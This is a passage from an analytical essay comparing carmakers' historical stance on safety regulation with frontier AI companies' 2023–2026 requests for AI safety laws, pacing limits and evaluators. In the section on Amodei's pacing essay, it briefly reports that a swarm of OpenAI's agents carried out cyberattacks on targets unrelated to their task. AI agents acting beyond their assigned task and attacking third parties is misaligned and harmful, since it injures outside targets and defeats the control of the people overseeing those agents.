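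The carmakers had also turned down a chance to improve safety together. In April 1965 the United Automobile Workers, a trade union, offered to support their campaign for a cut in the tax on cars if they spent some of the benefit on safety devices. The offer should have appealed to a company held back only by the cost of acting alone, although the carmakers may also have disliked bargaining with a union over the design of their cars.

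### Bugas's offer to Congress

American road deaths rose from 38,000 in 1960 to 53,000 in 1966. Senator Abraham Ribicoff held hearings on the government's role in traffic safety, and the lawyer Ralph Nader attacked the industry in his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. At a televised hearing in March 1966, GM's president, James Roche, apologised to Nader because the company had hired private detectives to investigate him. That month President Lyndon Johnson proposed a law that would let the government set safety standards if it found after two years that existing ones were inadequate. Leading senators wanted compulsory federal standards straight away.

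In April, John Bugas, a Ford vice-president, presented the Senate Commerce Committee with the industry's alternative, under which carmakers would police their own safety through a board of four company presidents and an outside chairman. They wanted an exemption from antitrust law so they could agree on voluntary standards. Bugas said they would already have pooled their safety information if they had not feared prosecution, and pointed out that the Justice Department was investigating their joint work on pollution controls.

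The next day the committee's chairman, Warren Magnuson, read out a letter from Donald Turner, the head of the department's antitrust division. Turner wrote that he was investigating "cooperative efforts to suppress, not to promote" the use of devices that reduce emissions. He said antitrust law had not stopped companies from developing safety devices together or exchanging information about standards where joint work seemed necessary. He made an exception for agreements with "unduly restrictive" side conditions, and a cautious lawyer might still have worried about which agreements that covered. But the letter greatly weakened the claim that antitrust law had kept cars dangerous.

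Bugas's plan also had no way to punish a company that ignored the standards, which is the protection a trapped rival would need most. The presidents of the companies being policed would have held four of the board's five seats. The plan fits the anticipation view much better, because it came when a law was already likely and would have replaced that law with something milder.

The carmakers also had reason to bargain because states might pass different laws. In 1961 they responded to a New York law by announcing that all 1962 models would have attachment points for front seat belts, so one large state could already change how they built cars for the whole country. Their 1966 plan proposed a stronger role for a compact through which states coordinated their equipment rules. Albaum reads this as implicitly admitting that mass production needed uniform standards.

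Joan Claybrook (2006), in *As Auto Safety Agency Turns 40, Challenges Remain*, accuses industry representatives of telling Congress that regulation was a matter for the states, then telling legislators in Iowa that only the federal government could regulate manufacturing. If she is right, they preferred whichever level of government was not about to regulate them. Claybrook ran the federal safety agency from 1977 to 1981 and was a long-standing opponent of the carmakers, so her account is not neutral.

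The carmakers dropped their opposition later in April. Their lawyer, Lloyd Cutler, then negotiated the details and won several concessions. Federal standards would preempt inconsistent state ones. The law would aim to prevent deaths and injuries but not damage to property, apparently at the industry's request. Both houses voted down criminal penalties. The bill then passed with no votes against it.

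Weingroff (2021) reports in *A Moment in Time* that *Automotive News* said the law had stripped the industry of its freedom, but Bugas called it "constructive legislation". Someone who knew only Bugas's remark might think the carmakers had wanted the law.

### The smog case: when cooperation held a standard down

Turner's investigation led the Justice Department to sue GM, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in January 1969, accusing them of conspiring since 1953 to delay pollution controls. One such control, the "blow-by" connection, fed unburned petrol back into the engine and cost the buyer $5 to $10. It became standard on 1963 models, but the government alleged that the companies could have installed it a year earlier and had agreed to wait.

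Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* lists the other main charges. Executives allegedly lied when they said it was "technologically impossible" to fit new exhaust controls to all 1966 models, and gave in only because outside companies had developed similar devices. The carmakers had also agreed to share patents, and the government said they used this agreement to limit what they paid outside inventors.

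If these charges were true, the industry had the opposite of a race to the bottom, because an agreement between the companies kept down a standard that competition would have raised. Once one company installs a device, regulators know that it works and can require every other company to install it too, so each carmaker saves money if nobody goes first. An antitrust exemption of the kind Bugas wanted for safety could have made such an agreement easier to hide.

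No court ever decided whether the charges were true. The companies denied them, and a grand jury investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone. The two sides settled in October 1969. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved the settlement in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), where the judge noted that the companies would not agree to any admission of liability. Cities and states wanted an admission because it would have helped them sue for triple damages.

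The settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on emissions or safety. In 1981 the Justice Department agreed to let these restrictions lapse. A judge overturned that agreement because the department had not explained it publicly and invited comments, as the law required (*United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc.*, C.D. Cal. 1981).

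### "We'll have to close down"

President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966. It required the government to set safety standards for new vehicles and banned the sale of any that failed them. According to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings*, the Act also allowed officials to enter and inspect factories, required manufacturers to notify the government and buyers of safety defects, and imposed fines for violations. Bugas's plan had lacked both inspection and penalties.

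The standards had to specify how a car should perform and let engineers decide how to achieve it. For example, a rule could limit how hard a steering column hits the driver in a crash. Both carmakers and their critics supported this approach.

When the government proposed its first standards, Henry Ford II, the chairman of Ford, called many of them "unreasonable, arbitrary and technically unfeasible". If the company couldn't meet the final versions, he said, "we'll have to close down". The Cry Wolf Project's *National Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* lists his remark among industry warnings about regulation. The Press' *Safety Standards May Close Plants* (1966) reports that Chrysler's head made a similar complaint in December 1966.

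The carmakers did not close down, but the government had changed some of the proposed standards before they took effect, so the companies' survival doesn't prove that every complaint was groundless. It suggests that Ford exaggerated, though, since he did not get all the changes he wanted. The first standards included rules on laminated windscreens, padded interiors and collapsible steering columns.

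The industry objected to some standards more than others. Bunch and Kubacki found that it considered the steering column standard a good one. Carmakers had done all the research for it themselves, so they already knew how to comply. The bumper standard was much more controversial. It set carmakers, who had to pay for stronger bumpers, against insurers, who pay to repair dented cars.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which now enforces the Act, estimates that its standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, or about 16,500 a year (NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*). In the underlying research, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) also put the benefits to society at $17.3 trillion and the costs at roughly $1 trillion, according to Collision Repair Mag.

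NHTSA was evaluating its own work, and it is hard to know which safety features carmakers would have installed anyway. They had made front lap belts standard in 1964, two years before the Act. But even if the standards produced only a tenth of the benefits, that tenth would still exceed the costs. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, credits the law with saving 3.5 million lives by 2014. That number is much less reliable, because the group seems to attribute the whole fall in deaths per mile to the law, although better roads and medical care must have contributed too.

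### Airbags: from resistance to a selling point

Seat belts protect only people who wear them, and few Americans did. From 1969 the government therefore considered requiring "passive restraints", which work without any action by the occupant, such as airbags or belts that fasten themselves when the door closes. GM and Ford had both helped to develop airbags, but they opposed requiring passive restraints.

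In April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, then Ford's president, took their complaints to President Richard Nixon, who secretly recorded the meeting. Iacocca told him that safety had "really killed all of our business" and called shoulder harnesses and headrests "complete wastes of money". Claybrook says that after this meeting the government delayed its airbag standard from 1973 to 1976. It then postponed the standard again, and in 1981 the Reagan administration revoked it.

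Insurance companies challenged the revocation, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the government had not justified it. The Court wrote that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost". The government had to reconsider, and in 1984 Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Dole ordered carmakers to phase in passive restraints. But she agreed to cancel the order if states with two-thirds of the population made drivers and passengers wear seat belts.

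Carmakers then paid for a campaign for state seat belt laws. This is the clearest case in their history of asking for binding rules, though the rules would bind motorists rather than the companies. The campaign closely fits the anticipation view, because each new state law brought the industry nearer to escaping a more expensive requirement. The laws probably still saved many lives. Too few states passed laws that met Dole's conditions, so passive restraints became compulsory in all new cars from the 1990 model year.

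Dole's order changed the companies' calculations because it let them choose how to comply. Suppose an airbag costs $300 and an automatic belt $100. Without a rule, a carmaker installs airbags only if they add at least $300 to what buyers will pay. Under the rule, it must spend at least $100 whichever it chooses, so an airbag only needs to be worth $200 more to buyers than an automatic belt. Many buyers thought airbags were safer than automatic belts. Albaum concludes that this is why airbags prevailed, although the rule did not specifically require them.

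Carmakers dropped their opposition to airbags for commercial reasons. Iacocca had moved from Ford to Chrysler, and by 1990 Chrysler was making driver airbags standard in all its American-built cars and advertising them. Its rivals then risked losing customers if they offered only belts. By the early 1990s buyers wanted airbags, so Ford and GM no longer had to fear paying for a device their customers did not want. In 1991 Congress required airbags for the driver and front passenger in all new cars by the 1998 model year. Companies that were already installing them had much less to lose from this law than from the rule they had fought in 1971.

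The law still mattered, because it required airbags on the passenger's side too and applied to any company that had hoped to keep using automatic belts. But carmakers were already producing airbags by then, so their mild reaction is weak evidence of how they would have treated such a law earlier. Mattel was in a similar position when it supported mandatory toy testing.

Albaum, who had worked for an insurer that supported airbags, thinks the case shows that regulation and markets are not simple opposites. American experience with airbags led drivers in Europe, Canada and Australia to demand them, so airbags spread there mainly through the market. By 2006 airbags had saved almost 25,000 American lives, according to Claybrook. Early passenger airbags also injured and killed some children and small adults, so some of the carmakers' doubts had been justified. The carmakers later worked with insurers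 and safety groups to develop safer airbags and to persuade parents to put children in the back seat.

### Automatic braking: a pledge kept and a rule postponed

Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not react. In 2016 twenty carmakers promised to put it in at least 95% of the new cars and light trucks they sold in the United States. NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, negotiated the pledge with them. The companies met the target for most vehicles several years ago and for heavier ones in 2026, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

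Fifty years after Bugas's offer, a voluntary standard had worked, and it had several advantages over his plan. Outsiders had helped to write it, and companies reported their progress in a public government docket. The twenty companies made nearly all the cars sold in the United States, so another carmaker was unlikely to undercut them. IIHS also rated each model's brakes, which gave buyers the kind of comparison they had lacked in 1966. When IIHS introduced a harder test in 2024, carmakers improved their systems again.

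The pledge was also easy to meet. A car passed if it slowed by 10 mph in a test at 25 mph, so it could still hit the vehicle in front at 15 mph. In 2021 Congress told the Department of Transportation to set a binding minimum standard, and in 2024 NHTSA issued one far more demanding than the pledge.

| | 2016 pledge | 2024 federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | At least 95% of each company's | All new cars and light trucks |
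| Car or truck ahead | Slow by 10 mph in one low-speed test, or by 5 mph in two | Avoid contact at speeds up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect them in daylight and darkness |
| Deadline | 2023, or 2026 for heavier vehicles | September 2029 for most carmakers |

A car's brakes must absorb about six times as much energy to stop it from 62 mph as from 25 mph. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) cites NHTSA's estimate that the rule would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year.

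The industry's trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider its automatic emergency braking rule, then wrote to Donald Trump after he won the 2024 election and urged him to reopen it. On 17 January 2025, three days before he took office, the association sued to have the rule repealed. In *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), it says that its members support the technology and have spent more than a billion dollars developing it. They object to the requirement to avoid all contact, which the association's head called "practically impossible with available technology". They would prefer the European standard, which also accepts systems that only make a collision less severe.

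Carmakers had said similar things about the first safety standards and, allegedly, about exhaust controls, so some scepticism is reasonable. But they had better evidence this time, because only one vehicle met the rule's stopping requirements in NHTSA's own tests. That car showed the standard was achievable, but not that every company could meet it across its range by 2029. The association also warned that the rule would have unsafe side effects. A system that brakes hard for no reason can cause a rear-end crash, and NHTSA is now asking for data on how often this happens.

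The industry behaved as the anticipation view would predict. Carmakers promised something they could easily deliver and opposed a law that required much more. If they hoped the pledge would satisfy Congress, it did so for only about five years. The advantage view explains less here, because the association represents companies of many sizes and sued on behalf of all of them.

The Trump administration asked the court to suspend the case in February 2025, and the association did not object. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for most carmakers to September 2031. In NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency's administrator says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models still struggled at high speeds and in poor light. But those cars went on sale more than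 four years before the original deadline, so the tests don't show what carmakers could have managed by then.

In her *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), Cathy Chase, who leads a coalition of insurers and safety groups, calls the delay unnecessary. She finds it odd that the same department is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

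The 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA finalizes the change, and the public has 60 days to comment once the government formally publishes the proposal. A carmaker whose brakes already meet the standard would have reason to defend the earlier date, since its rivals would have to catch up.

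## What the leading AI companies have asked for and what followed

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked Congress for regulation in 2023, when no American AI safety law was close to passing. The carmakers had offered to police themselves when a safety law was already on its way. On 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model can copy itself. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified at the same hearing, thought the government should regulate particular uses of AI instead.

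Six days later Altman and two colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence* on OpenAI's website. They proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new authority would inspect AI projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict what developers release. Companies below the threshold would need neither licences nor audits. They also suggested that the leading projects could agree on a maximum yearly increase in AI capability. They gave no figure for the threshold or the yearly increase.

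By May 2025 Altman was warier of regulation. Senator Ted Cruz asked him what would happen if the United States adopted a heavy-handed approval process like Europe's, and he said it would be "disastrous". He could still have supported a licence for only the largest systems, but OpenAI's policy proposals that spring did not include one.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei also testified in 2023 and asked for testing and auditing of new models. The company then spent several years campaigning mainly for a milder measure, transparency rules under which developers would disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, that nobody knew at the time what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a law written too early might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real risks. Legislators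 could use the evidence from these disclosures to write stricter laws later.

### Europe's AI Act

The European Union was already drafting its AI Act when Altman testified. Eight days after the hearing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, and two days later he wrote that it had no plans to leave. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the year before, arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, a category with strict duties. The final Act took that approach, though OpenAI was one of several companies that wanted it.

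Legislators instead wrote separate duties for general-purpose models, over the objections of the French developer Mistral. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models, whatever their revenue, must test the models and protect them from theft, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that helps companies show they are complying with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went further than the Act.

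### California's vetoed bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which forced the companies to take sides on a binding American safety rule. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut the model down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

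Anthropic said in July that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to penalise companies mainly for disasters that had happened and to have less power to act against poor precautions beforehand. It also opposed creating a new state agency. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted several of these changes. In August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

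OpenAI opposed the bill that same month, arguing that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. No such federal rules existed, and Congress was not about to pass any. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Musk supported it, although it would have applied to his company. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when he thought smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

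### The state laws that passed

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who warn of such risks, but it does not let the state stop a release.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, but OpenAI did not. In August 2025, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with the federal government. OpenAI had already signed the code, so under this proposal a separate Californian law would have placed almost no extra burden on it.

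New York's RAISE Act changed more on its way to becoming law. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the prohibition and greatly reduced the fines.

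OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the Act when Hochul signed it. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped to pass it. But in June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote on X that the company had no official position on the bill and that he worried about its breadth and its effect on smaller companies. Amodei's description therefore fits the bill's final months better than its early ones.

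| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
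| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

The revenue thresholds spare start-ups and universities the cost of compliance, but they also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. SB 53 requires less of frontier developers with revenue below $500 million, though they must still publish a report when they release a new model. The fines are small for companies that must comply in full. A developer with $20 billion in revenue risks a fine of $1 million per violation in California, or 0.005% of its revenue, and up to $600 million in Europe.

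Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which relied on published reports. Amodei counts it among the transparency laws that Anthropic helped to pass. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for some catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed SB 3444.

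### Preemption and campaign money

While states were writing AI laws, several companies asked the federal government to override them. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that companies that joined a voluntary federal partnership should get relief from state AI laws. That summer Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. Amodei argued against the ban in the New York Times, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

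President Trump tried again in December 2025, when he directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House (2026) then proposed a National Policy Framework for AI and asked Congress to preempt state laws that the administration considered too burdensome. Congress has not enacted the framework.

Companies and their executives also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a law that OpenAI said it supported. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations are weaker evidence of OpenAI's policy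 than a company donation would be.

Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own political committees, including one for state elections in California. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In June, Amodei also promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's new legislative proposals.

### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

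By then Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. He was particularly concerned by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests, and proposed a regulator like the FAA. He welcomed a recent executive order by Trump that gave the government a somewhat larger role, but wanted the government to do more.

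Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal published alongside an essay of the same name, would regulate only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. SB 53 places its heavier duties on companies with high revenue, so a well-funded laboratory that sells very little avoids them. Anthropic's spending test would cover such a laboratory if it spent enough. A developer with $100 million in revenue and a research budget of $300 million would remain exempt, however capable its model.

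Covered developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would have to publish regular risk reports, and at least one qualified independent evaluator would have to publish a review of those reports. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft, including by foreign governments and by their own employees.

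The framework would let the government "block or deter" the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. This was a large change for Anthropic, which in 2024 had asked California to limit enforcement before any harm had occurred. Amodei explains the change by saying that the risks had become definite enough to legislate about. That is plausible for cyberattacks, since Mythos had found the flaws, but he also says the biological risks were still to come.

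This was a request for a law that the government would enforce. However, the framework's wording was "block or deter", and fines alone can deter releases, so Congress could follow it without letting any official stop a model. Anthropic also suggested that policymakers could start with a lighter approach. It did not decide who should do the testing, and Amodei was willing to accept either a government agency or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects.

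Anthropic said Congress should preempt state law only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as the framework, and that states should keep their power over other matters, such as child safety and consumer protection.

### "Dario is right"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei went beyond testing and argued that companies should make their models more capable at a slower pace. One reason was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that summer on targets unrelated to their task. He feared that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

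In his plan, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier labs. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government support where antitrust law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Until they reached these, he wrote, American companies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

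*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three of Amodei's rivals responded to his essay the same day. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. An hour later Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

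None of these statements named a law, a limit or an enforcer. Berkowitz doubted whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant. He mentions no reply from Meta, and nobody in China was similarly changing their mind. The elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress were asking the House Speaker to keep them in session to act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders was campaigning for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced systems.

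### The White House accord

Trump met the heads of the largest technology companies on 29 September, and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia attended the meeting. The signatories therefore included Meta, which had rejected the European code.

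The companies committed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the standards include protection against AI systems accessing computers they should not reach. Amodei later wrote that the accord also encouraged steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

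The accord is a pledge that creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, so a company that skips an audit breaks no law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Enforcement depended on the companies' own directors and on auditors who had no power to punish the companies, though Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

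### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. A spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the June framework. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) sets out the bill's main terms. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

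Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each lab and its models periodically. The labs could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Both bills would require outside evaluation and preempt state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. But Anthropic's draft has no licences or standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

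The draft would also make it difficult to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

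Unlike the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft bill would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make stopping a dangerous model harder than it already was. Hashim, however, found that the bill improved on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, such as company security and automated AI research.

On at least one point, the draft contradicted the framework it was supposed to represent. In June Anthropic had said that governments and industry should set standards for evaluators, but the draft would bar the Commerce Department from ever setting any. If the draft also made dangerous models harder to block, it failed Anthropic's condition for preempting state law.

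*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft's wording on preemption was "not precise enough". He said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a company would not circulate its ideal bill, but argues that the draft still shows what Anthropic would have settled for.

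### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei asked for much more than the draft had contained. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the five elements that he wants in any federal law:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or start to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
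- Government agencies, or private testers that they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release.
- Every frontier lab would have to admit embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement.
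- The law would moderate the rate at which AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The power over training and internal use is new. The June framework dealt with release, but a model can help build its successor, or escape, before any customer uses it. Licensing testers would also address Bullock's objection to the October draft, if the government made the licences hard to get.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period before a company can use a much more capable model to develop the next one. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the length as 60 to 90 days. A company that finished training a model on 1 January could start using it to develop the next one in early March under the shorter period, or on 1 April under the longer one. It could keep working with its older models in the meantime, so the rule would slow the feedback from one generation to the next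 without stopping research.

Amodei also changed his position on preemption. According to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he now wants a federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Companies that obeyed the federal law would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. OpenAI's preferred bill in Illinois would have limited that liability.

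This is the clearest request for a binding rule that any frontier lab has made. Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because a single defector could put the public at risk. But he calls his text an early outline, and its most demanding parts are the vaguest. Before an agency could apply them, Congress would have to decide how much more capable a model must be to trigger the waiting period, what counts as an unacceptable risk, and how fast the industry may advance.

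### OpenAI's shared limits

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

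The yardstick came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed common limits eight days earlier. Pachocki wants labs to compare models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible score. OpenAI's published scores are all below 1 (roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and less than 0.8 for the latest models), so they must use a different scale, perhaps a logarithm.

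Labs would promise not to cross the limits until they understood their models' behaviour better and had better tools to monitor it. A common score such as perplexity would make that promise easier to check, but it would capture only part of the danger. Perplexity mainly reflects the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Later training can make a model much more useful, or more dangerous, while barely improving this score. Pachocki partly allows for this by proposing limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

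OpenAI was asking for coordination between labs, although Altman had also told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. The post says only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if labs later agree on a number, but until they do, the proposal sets no specific limit that a lab could violate.

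In 2023, OpenAI proposed a threshold for the most capable AI systems and an international authority to inspect those above it. A proposal three and a half years later again included the threshold but no inspecting authority, although the systems had become far more capable.

Other companies made less specific requests that week. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation". VandeHei and Allen report no new proposal from Meta or Musk. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, rejected Amodei's plan as regulatory capture.

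### What had become law

By 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing, there were "no new laws, no real enforcement", as VandeHei and Allen put it. Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act or any other federal law on frontier model safety. The binding American rules were state laws. SB 53 had been in force since January, and the RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act applied to American companies that offered their models there.

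No American law in force gave a government agency the power Amodei had asked for on 30 November, which was to stop a frontier model before its release or slow the development of the next one. The state laws required companies to describe their precautions.

Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, has said AI will be a top priority. Trump could veto any bill they pass, and Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the administration to do so. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so the Democrats would need many Republican votes.

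## Whether the AI companies' requests fit the trap

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that if one lab slows down alone, it falls behind the others, which is the central claim of the escape view. But the answers to the test questions differ between the two companies, and neither company's record fits a single view throughout.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did it ask before a law became likely? | For testing, yes. It asked for a power to block models only in 2026 | Yes, for licences in 2023 |
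| Would the rule cost it something? | Yes, if Congress adopts the long waiting period | Unclear, because its 2026 proposal sets no limit |
| Would the rule fall harder on rivals? | Small developers would be exempt | Unclear |
| What terms did it seek? | A draft bill that made models hard to block, then a stricter outline | Relief from state laws in 2025 |
| Does it want outside checks? | Yes, though its draft set no standards for evaluators | It proposed an inspecting authority in 2023 but not in 2026 |

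Congress has not enacted such a rule, so nobody knows yet whether the companies would defend one after the pressure for it had passed.

### What the labs say they gave up

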